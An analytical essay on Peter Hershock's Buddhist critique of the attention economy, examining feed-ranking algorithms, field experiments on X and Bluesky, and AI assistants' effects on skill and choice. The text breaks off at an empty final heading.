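# Peter D. Hershock on AI, the attention economy and the colonization of consciousness

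## Hershock's argument and its Buddhist sources

Peter D. Hershock is a philosopher at the East-West Center, a research and education institute in Honolulu, who uses Buddhist ideas to think about present-day technology. Much of his recent work concerns the attention economy, in which companies capture people's attention and turn it into revenue. Hershock argues that machine-learning systems built for that purpose, and trained on records of what people choose, weaken people's capacity to direct their own attention, and with it their capacity to act freely. He calls the result the "colonization of consciousness", in which companies and states gain control over what people attend to and want by feeding their desires rather than by using force.

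Hershock's argument has two parts. The first is that a system that keeps giving people what they want also trains them to keep wanting. The second is that people who cannot direct their attention cannot freely form intentions. Both parts come from Buddhist teaching, though they rely on only some of it.

### From Bali to the 2021 book

Hershock grew up Catholic and began practising Buddhism in 1978 with a Korean Zen teacher. In AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*, he traces his interest in technology to a trip to Bali in the mid-1980s, where local children could discuss the American television series *MacGyver* but did not know the *Mahābhārata*, a great epic of their own Hindu tradition. He concluded that media technology was colonizing consciousness, as older empires had colonized land and labour. The evidence is thin, because it is a traveller's impression of some children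 with no earlier generation to compare them with, but it gave him the metaphor he has used ever since.

Hershock used the metaphor well before smartphones. *Reinventing the Wheel* (Hershock, 1999) has a section titled "The Colonization of Consciousness", in a chapter that opens with how colonial powers extend control by cultivating dependence. Barnhart's (2001) review of the book highlights its idea of "technologies of control", tools that bring some piece of the world under our control while reducing our involvement with it. A sledgehammer, for example, makes a rock's size and shape depend more on our will and less on the rock itself, and it keeps our hands off the rock. The computer is the extreme case, because everything on the screen becomes a button. According to Barnhart, Hershock concluded that people grow narcissistic, because their surroundings increasingly reflect their own wants,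 and nihilistic, because such surroundings show them what they want but never why they want it.

Hershock aimed the 1999 version largely at television. Another reviewer, Graham (2000), quotes him as blaming the technology of mass mediation itself, whatever programmes it carries, for draining viewers' "attention-energy", the natural resource of the colonized mind. Graham, only half convinced, replied that modern media also carry information that lets people improve their lives. Hershock therefore first made the charge of colonization, which he now directs at machine learning, against a medium that sent everyone the same programme. A reader who thinks he overstated the case against television has some reason to ask what the newer systems do differently.

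His answer took shape in China, where he spent six months on a Berggruen Institute fellowship in 2017–18 and was alarmed by how fast social media and smartphones were spreading through daily life. He gave a lecture at Harvard in February 2020, *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy*. The book he had begun on the fellowship still had a working title then, and it was published in 2021 as *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology*.

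The book has nine chapters. Hershock starts with Buddhism as a "philosophical repertoire", then turns to the history of artificial intelligence and the revolution he thinks is under way. The fourth chapter, "Total Attention Capture and Control", is about a future to avoid. In the next two, he looks for an ethical response to it, considering Confucian conduct and Socratic reasoning alongside Buddhist consciousness. The seventh is about cultivating "responsive virtuosity", and in the last two he proposes a "middle path" through data governance and education. Hershock has since published *Consciousness Mattering* (2023) and, according to American University's *Peter D. Hershock, East-West Center*, is a founding member of Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI.

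### Predicaments, karma and two kinds of attention

Hershock states the argument most compactly in *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* (2020), a journal paper published the year before the book. There he distinguishes problems from predicaments. Someone with a problem, such as a leaking pipe, knows what they want but lacks the means to get it. A predicament arises when people become aware that their own values and aims conflict. No technique can solve a predicament, and people can resolve it only by getting clear about the conflict and committing themselves to different values and conduct.

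Hershock's model of a predicament is climate change. In the Harvard lecture he argued that humanity has understood the danger for fifty years and has the science and the engineering, but has still failed to act because its environmental, economic, political and cultural values conflict. He considers AI a predicament too. Engineers speak of the "alignment problem", meaning how to get AI systems to do what designers and users want. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) replies that there is also an "alignment predicament": a system that does exactly what people want will amplify the conflicts among the things they want. The line between problems and predicaments is less sharp than he draws it, because technical advances can help with a predicament too. Cheap solar panels do not settle any dispute about values, but they make it much less expensive to take one side.

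The distinction draws on the Buddhist teaching of interdependence, that things arise only in relation to other things. Hershock takes it in a strong form, in which relations are more basic than the things related, and an individual person or object is an abstraction from them. He values the teaching mainly as therapy, a way of seeing where trouble comes from. It does not follow that close relationships are good. Graham, reviewing the 1999 book, wrote that in much of the world putting relationship above individuality is "the stuff of abuse", and described learning to appreciate life only after leaving a small community where a few people and a lot of alcohol set the tone. Hershock can accept the example, since he sees suffering as a distortion of relationships. But no one can tell from interdependence alone which relationships to keep.

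Hershock also draws on karma, which he understands as something closer to habit with consequences than to the popular idea of a cosmic ledger of rewards and punishments. He holds that lasting patterns of values, intentions and actions bring about matching patterns of experience and opportunity. Someone who treats every disagreement as a contest, for example, ends up living among opponents. He applies this to all *duḥkha*, a Sanskrit word usually translated as suffering, which he renders as "conflict, trouble, and suffering". On his account, it is never due to chance, destiny or natural law, and always to our own karma. This is hard to believe of the suffering an earthquake causes, even if the responsibility is partly collective, as he told AI & Faith. But his argument about technology depends only on the narrower claim that what people repeatedly do shapes what they later notice, want and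 find possible.

Buddhists traditionally name craving (*taṇhā*), the clinging kind of desire, as a cause of *duḥkha*. Craving is linked to attention, for which the general Buddhist term is *manasikāra*. Hershock contrasts two forms of attention. In *ayoniśomanasikāra*, something attracts or distracts a person's attention involuntarily, especially through its superficial and craving-inducing features, as when a phone buzzes during a conversation. In *yoniśomanasikāra*, the person directs attention deliberately and keeps it there, especially in ways that put relationships right, as when listening to a friend across the table.

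Each definition combines two ideas, who directs attention and whether it is directed toward something good, and the first can be satisfied without the second. A man can deliberately concentrate on a grudge for years. The early Buddhist texts count cases like this as unwise attention, and the Sabbāsava Sutta also includes earnestly pondering questions such as whether one existed in the past. In Buddhist terms, then, control over one's attention is only part of what makes it free, and a company that returned all control to its users would not by itself make them wise.

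### The spiral of wanting

Hershock thinks karma works in spirals, and the one that matters most here concerns wanting. Hershock gives it in a single dense sentence, which unpacks like this:

1. People try to get what they want, and try to get better at it.
2. Getting better at getting what one wants depends on getting better at wanting.
3. Wanting requires a sense of lack, because nobody wants what they feel they already have.
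4. So getting better at wanting depends on feeling a lack again and again, which means not finally wanting whatever one gets.
5. The pursuit of always getting what one wants therefore produces more want, and more dissatisfaction, the better it goes.

Someone who starts making espresso at home likes the coffee from their first machine. To make better coffee, they have to learn to notice what is wrong with it, perhaps that it is a little sour and thin, and using that skill means finding today's cup deficient. A new grinder fixes the sourness, but their palate sharpens again, and by autumn they would pour away the coffee that delighted them in January. They get what they want more reliably than before but stay pleased with it for less time.

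Hershock describes a parallel spiral for control. To gain more control, people must keep seeing their situation as needing it, so they control their surroundings ever more tightly and never feel they have finished.

The espresso drinker is a favourable example, but many desires behave differently. People with running water can quench their thirst far more efficiently than people who walk to a well, yet they have not become thirstier. The second step of the argument is weak because "getting better at wanting" is ambiguous. It might mean knowing more exactly what one wants, which helps a person get it but need not involve a growing sense of lack. Or it might mean wanting more things, more intensely, which does involve lack but isn't needed to become good at getting water, a quiet flat or a reliable bus. The argument for a spiral works only if the phrase shifts from the first meaning to the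 second. The fading pleasure of a new possession is not enough to establish the spiral either, since someone who stops enjoying coffee may simply stop caring about it.

Hershock's own ideals raise a further difficulty. Translators usually render the Buddhist term *kuśala* as "wholesome" or "skillful", but Hershock translates it as virtuosity and compares it to musical performances that set new standards of musicianship. Such conduct keeps raising the standard of what counts as good, so the merely good falls short and a virtuoso is never finished. If the espresso drinker's problem were restlessness, the bodhisattva (the figure in Mahāyāna Buddhism who vows to work for the liberation of all beings) would have the same problem.

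A distinction Hershock had already drawn in 1999, between wanting and desiring, separates them. As Barnhart reports it, desiring involves an element of respect for what one desires, while wanting turns it into an extension of oneself. A good teacher, for example, desires that students excel. After each success there is a harder piece of music or a harder proof to try, so the desire never ends. But its standard comes from the students. The teacher is not using their achievements to fill a gap in his or her own life, and a student's success does not become stale once it arrives.

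That exception is worth making, but it narrows the argument. If some unending desires are fine and some ordinary ones can be satisfied, the spiral no longer follows from desire itself. Hershock can then claim it only for certain desires under certain conditions, such as desires for novelty or the next refinement where somebody profits when satisfaction wears off. Hershock's later writing moves toward this narrower claim. In the 2025 essay, Hershock complains that digital platforms "accelerate desire turnover", a claim about a business that evidence could support or refute.

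### From attention to intention

The other strand is shorter and does not depend on the spiral. Hershock gave it in nearly the same words in two essays, one from 2024 and one from January 2025. Its central term is freedom-of-attention, the trained ability to direct one's own attention without compulsion. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the later version runs:

- Without freedom-of-attention there can be no true freedom-of-intention.
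- Without freedom-of-intention, "the line between choice and compulsion dissolves".
- The digital attention economy, because its designers aim at capturing attention, puts at risk people's capacity to cultivate freedom-of-attention.
- It therefore puts at risk the difference between choosing and acting under compulsion.

There is a good case for the premise linking attention to intention. To form an intention, a person has to keep some options in mind, along with reasons for and against them, for long enough to settle on one. Whoever controls what the person attends to, and for how long, therefore influences which intentions they form. But a person's attention can be captured for a moment without any loss of freedom. A baby's cry seizes a parent's attention, and the parent who gets up to comfort the child still acts freely. The premise is believable only if freedom-of-attention means a standing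 capacity, which a person can have more or less of and can lose through disuse. Hershock's phrase "capacities for cultivating" it suggests that he intends this. But if the freedom comes in degrees, so does its loss, and "dissolves" is too strong a word for what follows, because a line can become blurrier for only some people and in only some parts of their lives.

The claim about choice and compulsion also has two readings. It could mean that the difference between them disappears, or that the person can no longer tell them apart. Hershock seems to mean the second in his 2024 Buddhistdoor Global essay, *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, where he compares algorithms to electrodes in the brain that cause behaviour people then claim as the product of their own free will. On that reading, the claim does not fit people who say they spend more time on an app than they want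 to, because they can still tell choice from compulsion. The worrying case is the person whose wants have changed so thoroughly that no regret remains. Neither that person nor an observer could distinguish this state from enjoying the app. If regret shows that the system compels people and the absence of regret shows that it compels them more deeply, then no report from users can count against Hershock. Only a comparison of what people attend to and want with and without the system could do so.

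### The same conclusion without Buddhism

James Williams, who worked at Google before turning to philosophy at Oxford, defended a very similar position in *Stand out of our Light* (2018). He starts from John Stuart Mill's claim that the "inward domain of consciousness" is the first region of human liberty. Williams reads this as a freedom of attention, without which he thinks freedom of speech is meaningless. For him, paying attention to one thing means giving up everything else one could have attended to. Watching an extra episode of a series, for example, means giving up the talk one might have had with an anxious child.

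Williams, in *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light*, says that digital technologies "privilege our impulses over our intentions". In the short term they distract people from what they want to do, and in the long term from the lives they want to live. At worst they damage the capacity for reflection, so that people find it harder, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's phrase, to "want what we want to want". Hershock also moves from attention to intention, but he draws on Buddhist training rather than Frankfurt's idea of wants about wants. Both men also fear a point past which people would lack the capacities they need in order to recover.

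Williams is careful to assume little in *Freedom of Attention*, the third part of the book. He says his moral claims depend only on people behaving differently in different environments, not on addiction or any rewiring of the brain. He is less careful about evidence, and compares demanding randomized trials before reforming the attention economy to asking for proof that an advancing army has bullets in its guns. The comparison assumes that the army is hostile and that its weapons work, and a sceptic would mostly want evidence for those two assumptions.

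Williams also raises an objection that bears on Hershock's approach. He has no confidence in mindfulness courses for technology workers, and calls it dangerous and futile to hope that design will improve once enough executives think of it "in Eastern religious terms". He argues that such language has no connection to the philosophical foundations of Western liberal democracy and so cannot guide it. This seems a fair criticism of corporate mindfulness, but it is weaker against Hershock, whose subject includes China. Hershock also denies that any existing ethical framework is sufficient, and asks for contributions from liberalism, Confucianism, Islam and indigenous traditions as well as Buddhism.

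Williams and Hershock disagree about what freedom is. Williams wants people to direct their own lives. Hershock thinks the attention economy produces self-defining individuals who "freely" ignore their interdependence. He admires the freedom people show in keeping commitments, and he says explicitly that this freedom is not a function of choice.

### Karma and physicalism

Williams gets from captured attention to weakened will using only Mill and Frankfurt, so that part of Hershock's case can stand without karma or his attack on physicalism (the view that everything, including the mind, is physical), which takes up much of the 2024 essay. In that essay, Hershock calls the reduction of consciousness to brain function a Buddhist "heresy" and says that giving it up is now as crucial to progress on the Buddhist path as giving up belief in a permanent self. He cites studies in which meditation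 is associated with a loosening of established neural networks, and others in which people's brain activity synchronizes when they collaborate but not when they compete. He proposes that brains and bodies are the infrastructure of consciousness, as roads are the infrastructure of transport.

The studies of meditation and collaboration do not favour Hershock over physicalists, who think that mental states are brain states and so expect both activities to show up in the brain. His real target is the narrower doctrine that consciousness and intentions are side effects which cause nothing. If that were true, freedom-of-intention would be worthless. But most physicalists reject it, including Daniel Dennett, whom Hershock quotes as its spokesman and who spent much of his career defending a kind of free will compatible with a physical brain. Hershock's argument requires only that intentions affect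 what people do, not that they be anything more than the workings of the brain. If anything, his comparison of algorithms to electrodes is easier to take seriously for someone who thinks intentions are just brain activity.

Hershock's own publications support this. His January 2025 essay for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology, keeps the steps from attention to intention to choice. It leaves out physicalism, and the argument is no weaker without it. A few months later, Hershock (2025) took up reductive science again in *AI, Consciousness, and the Evolutionary Frontier*.

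Hershock's argument about desire is harder to separate from karma, or from some equivalent idea. Williams objects to technology whose goals differ from those of its users, and he wants the two aligned, including with the goals people hold on reflection. Hershock is worried even by technology that achieves this. At Harvard he described a system that feeds back to people "precisely what we have asked for and wanted", and gave that as the reason for concern. A person's considered, wholehearted wants may themselves be the source of the trouble, and a machine that served them perfectly would leave that person with no occasion to find out. This argument requires a view of what is good for people that does not reduce to what they want, even on reflection. Buddhism supplies one in *kuśala*, and an Aristotelian or most religions could supply another. Someone who thinks that a life goes well exactly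 when a person gets what they would want on reflection has no reason to accept Hershock's objection to such a machine, though they might still agree with everything he says about distraction.

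## Social media and search: turning attention into data and influence

Hershock thinks companies are already building something like that machine with social media feeds and search engines. He traces its origins through the business of selling attention. People have always competed for attention, and in his Harvard lecture he gave the examples of royal regalia, the incense and banners of religious ceremonies, and the jacket he was wearing. Mass-circulation newspapers, and later broadcasting, allowed companies for the first time to gather attention in bulk and sell it. Publishers attract an audience with news or entertainment, and advertisers pay to show that audience their products. Hershock calls this the Attention Economy 1.0 in his 2020 paper, and for its history he relies on *The Attention Merchants* (2016) by the legal scholar Tim Wu.

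Hershock takes the underlying logic from the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Reading and watching use up attention, so every new magazine or channel competes for the same waking hours.

Under this older system, everyone saw the same advertisement, and the advertiser learned little about any of them. A soap company could tell that sales had risen after a campaign, but not who had noticed the advertisement or why. Through the internet and smartphones, companies now address people one at a time and record what each of them does in response. Hershock calls this the Attention Economy 2.0, and he argues that this is how the newer systems differ from television.

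### The data loop

Twitter, now called X, is a well-documented example. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes how Twitter's software ranked posts in April 2023. For each post, the software predicted whether the user would engage in any of ten ways, such as replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes.

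Suppose a man stops at an angry post about cycle lanes and types a reply. The app has captured some of his attention and recorded his reply. The company uses that record, and millions of other people's, to train a model that predicts what each user will respond to. The next time he opens the app, it shows more posts about cycle lanes near the top. He stays longer, so the company can show him more advertisements and collect more records to train on.

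The ranking itself is a weighted sum. For each kind of engagement, the software multiplies the predicted probability by a weight, then adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Say the man has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.027, or about 0.23. If he has a 2% chance of liking an angry post and a 2% chance of replying to it, that post scores 0.02 + 0.54, or 0.56. The angry post ranks higher, although he is ten times more likely to like the garden photo.

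Hershock says that users of these systems do "double duty" as consumers of individually targeted goods and services and as producers of the training data that improves the targeting. A newspaper reader in 1950 was only a consumer. Each user's responses also help the company predict what will hold the attention of similar people, so they affect more than that user's own feed.

*How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (ProMarket, 2025) explains that most social media revenue comes from advertising and depends on users viewing or clicking as many advertisements as possible. This gives the company a financial reason to run the loop. Search engines also earn money from advertising and can learn from clicks. But the worry about captured attention applies less directly to search, because people start a search with something they already want to find out, which a feed doesn't require.

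At Harvard, Hershock also told a story about a friend who left her wedding ring in a hotel bathroom in Europe. She and her husband talked about the loss in their rental car, and when they went online at the next hotel, they saw pop-up advertisements for wedding bands. Hershock concluded that the car's GPS system had been passing on their conversation. He called the story "anecdotal", and it does not show that devices listen in. The couple might have typed something about the ring, or the advertisements might have been a coincidence they noticed only because of the loss. His argument does not depend on the story, because people already give away plenty of data by clicking, searching and lingering.

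### Why a few companies win

Hershock thinks this economy tends toward monopoly because of how networks grow. Growth leaves most members of a hierarchy further from the top, where positions are worth most, but it makes a network more valuable to its members. A messaging service with 10 members has 45 possible pairs of correspondents, and one with 100 has 4,950. In an undated lecture handout, *Valuing Intelligence*, Hershock adds that successful networks either absorb their competitors or starve them of members, until people see joining as necessary. His example at Harvard was Facebook's purchase of Instagram, then a company with 13 employees, for $1 billion. He also grants that users benefit from the convenience of a service that everyone uses.

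To show how far concentration has gone, Hershock writes in the 2020 paper that Google and Facebook receive 83% of all new online advertising revenue worldwide and three Chinese companies another 15%. These figures, from June 2017, cannot be added together because they are shares of different totals. According to his source, Axios' *Tech giants eating the advertising world* (2017), Google and Facebook were expected to take 83% of each additional advertising dollar, while the Chinese companies had 15% of all global advertising. In the article, the five companies' combined share was about two-thirds of all advertising money.

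More recent figures support his general point. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) projects global advertising revenue of $1.3 trillion for the year, up 8.9%. According to Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026), the three largest sellers outside China are Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta (Facebook's) and Amazon. Their combined share of total advertising revenue has risen from 43.8% to 57.6% in five years. The article also cites the analyst Brian Wieser, who says AI recommendation engines are increasing the time people spend on platforms, as one would expect from Hershock's loop.

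However, the leading companies have changed. Neither Amazon nor ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the five companies in the 2017 article, and ByteDance now ranks near the top worldwide. Network effects lock people in less than Hershock suggests when joining a second network is free. TikTok also didn't need a new user's friends, because it recommends videos by strangers. It needed data on what people watched, and a large company gets more of that too. So the loop may do more than networks of friends to keep the market concentrated, though it hasn't kept the same companies on top.

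### What "colonization" means

Hershock argues that companies and governments are now playing a "New Great Game" for control of human attention and, through it, of consciousness. The original Great Game was the nineteenth-century rivalry between the British and Russian empires in Central Asia, but Hershock uses the name more loosely, for imperial competition over land and labour.

In his 2025 essay, Hershock names two powers that the players gain from the loop. "Epistemic" power is the ability to predict what people will do, believe and want. "Ontic" power is the ability to produce patterns of thought, emotion and action in them. A company that can tell which of its users are about to give up smoking has epistemic power, and if it can get some of them to change their minds, it has ontic power too. Predicting behavior isn't enough to control it, but a company that runs a feed can turn epistemic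 power into ontic power by repeatedly changing what people see and recording how they respond.

In his 2024 essay for Buddhistdoor Global, Hershock calls the attention economy "a digital extension of the infrastructure of human consciousness". He compares it to languages and cultures, which also make some practices easier and others harder. But nobody owns a language or keeps adjusting it to sell more advertising, as companies do with their feeds. Colonial railways are a closer match. Many ran from mines and plantations to ports because their owners wanted exports. Local people used the trains and benefited from them, but had no say in where the tracks went. The colonial comparison holds best here, because social media users also benefit from feeds but have little say in how they work.

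Colonization is a weaker comparison when it comes to force. Empires conquered land and kept it, whereas Facebook's users signed up, many of them enjoy it, and each day they could give their attention to something else. People's attention also wasn't independent territory to begin with, because parents, schools and churches were shaping it long before any company did.

Hershock told AI & Faith that nothing can happen without people's willing engagement, and at Harvard he described a "logic of domination through choice and craving" that uses no coercion. But willingness is most of what separates a customer from a colonial subject, so he needs another reason to call this domination. Network effects are part of one, since a mother whose child's school organizes everything in one group chat has little real choice about joining. Craving would add to it if feeds lead people to want things they otherwise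 wouldn't, which researchers can test.

### Zuboff, craving and the state

Hershock takes the term "surveillance capitalism" from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). It means business that profits by collecting data on people's behaviour to predict and steer it. In the handout, he also borrows her idea of people's "rights to the future", which he thinks predictive systems threaten. If a company can predict and steer what people will do, they have less freedom to decide their own futures.

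Hershock adds to this the Buddhist account of craving, so protecting privacy would not be a sufficient remedy for him. A feed that kept all its data on the user's own phone and asked permission for every use might meet the objection to surveillance, but it could still strengthen the clinging kind of desire and, through the spiral of wanting he describes, leave the user less content.

Hershock also stresses the role of governments, arguing that companies' power over data ultimately depends on states that permit the erosion of privacy or say nothing about it. In return, states gain means of surveillance and persuasion that, he says, make Nazi propaganda machines look like rotary phones. He calls these alliances "arranged marriages" between the attention economy and the surveillance state. He treats the American, European and Chinese versions as the same arrangement marketed differently, with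 the aim of producing desirable citizens as well as desirable consumers.

Hershock cites the use of social media to influence the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election, along with the Chinese government's trials of a commercially designed social credit system. Only the Chinese case is an alliance between companies and that country's own government. At Harvard, he said that the American government can get all the data gathered on its citizens whenever it wants, through "fusion centers" where companies store it. This overstates the government's access. Fusion centers are government offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence, and officials usually need a legal order, or have to pay, to get what a company holds. It matters a great deal to dissidents whether a company or a court can refuse to give the government data.

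Still, "colonization" suits the state's part in this better than the company's. A person can delete an app but cannot easily leave a country.

### What people click and what they say they want

Hershock warns in the 2020 paper that, unless people change course, these systems will deliver to each person "exactly and only what we want". At Harvard he said much the same about the system already in place. Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's version in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

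Users rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher than the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the other political side. Yet in Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

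So the algorithm showed people posts they would react to, and in politics these were often posts they said they would rather not see. Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in the autumn of 2024. They compared the values that 715 American users said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average) but slightly negatively with the values the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a slight match.

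Replies may explain it. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts that did not. The algorithm weights replies heavily, so arguing with a post may lead it to show a person more like it. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation causally, and their records of individual engagement come from only 149 people.

Hershock's description of present-day feeds is therefore wrong if "want" means what people say they want. The error barely weakens his case, because a feed that relies on provoked reactions fits his idea of involuntarily captured attention better than one that gave people what they say they want. It also suggests an obvious way to fix feeds: rank posts by what users ask for.

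Milli and colleagues simulated that as well, by re-ranking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets from political opponents became scarcer. The pool of tweets was small, the engagement algorithm had picked half of it, and a platform could offer more civil opponents. Still, the result looks much like what Hershock calls a "karmic cul-de-sac", a pleasant place built to fit a person's existing values, where nothing prompts them to change. At 65, he told his Harvard audience that he would not have wanted the values he had at 16 fed back to him for the rest of his life.

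### How a feed changes its users

Surveys of this kind cannot show whether a feed changes the people who use it, because researchers have to assign feeds at random and see what changes over time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

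Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm engaged more with the platform, by 0.14 standard deviations. Their views on policy and current events also shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed changed none of these attitudes. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram tested only this switch and also found no political effect.

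Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them posts by conservative activists, and some of them began following those activists. Turning the algorithm off does not undo those follows, and a chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a person follows. By the end, the chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The explanation is not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may differ in other ways from those who kept the default.

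This is the best evidence so far for Hershock's ontic power, which works here much as he says karma does, through small repeated choices that shape what a person later encounters. Someone who returned to the chronological feed would see only accounts they had chosen to follow, and might never realize that the algorithm had influenced those choices. But the effects were modest, with no detectable change in which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. They may also be specific to X, since Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little sign of people being confined to views they already share.

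The experiment is also relevant to the spiral of wanting. If getting more of what holds their attention made people less satisfied within weeks, those who switched to the algorithm should have reported lower wellbeing, and they did not. But seven weeks is a short time, and a general question about life satisfaction might miss growing restlessness. The researchers also did not measure how well people could direct their attention, the ability Hershock most fears they will lose.

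A second field experiment found even less change in behavior. William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller and left-leaning network, to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 American election (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). Compared with a chronological feed, one ranked by predicted engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky less than people whose feed limited the reach of extreme users, so ranking by engagement may not maximize users' enjoyment.

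Hershock says these systems both return people's existing desires to them and manufacture new ones. The results from X suggest how both could be true. The algorithm promoted conservative posts to users of every party, but the users whose views shifted were mostly Republicans and independents, who were already more inclined to agree with those posts. A feed that works this way reinforces what a person already half believes. Its influence is much weaker than that of the brain electrodes to which Hershock compares it, though it may be just as hard for the person to notice.

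## Assistants and chatbot companions: handing over effort and choice

Unlike a feed, which only chooses what to show people, an assistant also does things for them. In his Harvard lecture, Hershock described one called Viv, built by members of the team behind Apple's Siri. A man can tell Viv to send his mother a dozen roses for her 70th birthday, book a table for seven o'clock at the restaurant she likes, and have a car collect her. He doesn't need to name the restaurant, because Viv can identify it from his emails to his mother and her Facebook posts.

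Hershock's worry here is about the effort the man no longer makes. Nothing in this story distracts him or makes him want something new, so if anything is wrong, it isn't captured attention. He wanted to please his mother, and she gets a good evening. But to choose the restaurant himself, he would have had to think about what she enjoys, and perhaps ring his sister and learn that their mother has gone off Italian food. In *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending*, a short essay for Georgetown University, Hershock (2026) writes that attention shows what people care about and also nourishes their relationships. On that view, planning the birthday is part of caring for her.

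### Supplementing and supplanting

Hershock uses "smart services" to mean AI services that do for people what once took their own effort. At Harvard he said it was fine for these services to supplement intelligent human practices, but not to supplant them. An assistant that reminds a son that his mother's birthday is next week supplements his care, but it supplants that care if he tells it to deal with her birthdays from now on. Hershock's own example falls in between, since the man in it remembered the date and knew what kind of evening he wanted.

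The distinction needs an account of which efforts are worth keeping. Washing machines replaced scrubbing, and few people miss it. Hershock's examples of practices at risk are remembering, research, parenting and governing. In a working paper from the same year, *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology*, Hershock (2020) says more about what these practices share. He defines intelligence as "adaptive conduct", which means adjusting to circumstances that one cannot fully predict. Keeping up with what a 70-year-old woman likes takes a good deal of this adjustment, while ringing a florist takes very little.

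Elsewhere, Hershock is more critical of supplementing. In his 2020 journal paper, he says that these systems "now supplement and may eventually supplant" human practices, and in the 2025 essay he objects to both. Loss of skill could explain why supplementing would lead to supplanting. People who stop doing something get worse at it, so the service looks better by comparison, and they hand over more.

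### What happens to skill

At Harvard, Hershock called this "de-skilling" and compared it to muscles atrophying without use. His evidence was that his younger son could remember phone numbers and give directions to his own house, which he thought most people his son's age could not do. Even if he is right, forgetting phone numbers has done little obvious harm.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) give much better evidence in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes their experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. During practice sessions, one group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface like ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers. A control group had only textbooks and other traditional resources.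 All the students then took an exam without help.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that, while practicing, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, but the GPT Base group scored 17% lower. Bastani and colleagues think students had used GPT Base, the unrestricted chatbot, as a "crutch".

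The experiment had a control group, so its results are evidence that the chatbot caused the lower marks. They also show how supplanting can go unnoticed, because a student who judged by the practice sessions would have thought they were doing very well. Even with the guarded tutor, the large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

However, the experiment does not fully support Hershock's picture of atrophy, because failing to acquire a skill, as these students did, is different from losing one as an adult. The results also suggest that a chatbot can supplement a student's effort without supplanting it, since a change of design prevented most of the harm. Companies may not choose that design, though, because a student with homework due tomorrow may well prefer a chatbot that gives answers.

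### The karmic cul-de-sac

The man loses little by using an assistant for one birthday. Hershock is more concerned about people who let such services arrange most of their lives. He thinks they could end up in a karmic cul-de-sac like the one a feed can create, except that their offline lives would also be fitted to what they already want. At Harvard he spoke of clothes cut from a body scan, and of people who never hear music they dislike or meet anyone who strongly disagrees with them. Children who grew up with virtual friends and AI teachers might never have a disappointing playtime or, later, have to learn to get along with a difficult colleague.

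In the 2020 paper, Hershock calls these "heavenly" lives, in which people no longer need to learn from their mistakes. The word fits Buddhist cosmology, where the gods live so pleasantly that they have little reason to practise, though even they die and are reborn. The traditional story of the Buddha's youth gives some reason for hope. His father kept him in a palace full of pleasures, away from old age, sickness and death, but he saw them on trips outside and left home to look for a way beyond suffering. The man who has Viv book the restaurant could be prompted to look for one too, since Viv can't stop his mother from growing old.

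The cul-de-sac is also hard to reconcile with the spiral of wanting, in which people never finally want what they get. If the spiral is real, people in the cul-de-sac will often be dissatisfied, and dissatisfaction is one reason people question how they live. At Harvard, Hershock said both that the systems would give people the chance never to be disappointed and that people would keep needing more.

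Both could be true if the dissatisfaction stays shallow. A man bored by tonight's film asks for a better one and gets it in seconds, so he is never bored long enough to wonder whether he wants to spend his evenings watching films. On this reading, the service only has to be quick, even if nothing it offers satisfies him for long.

### The ethical singularity

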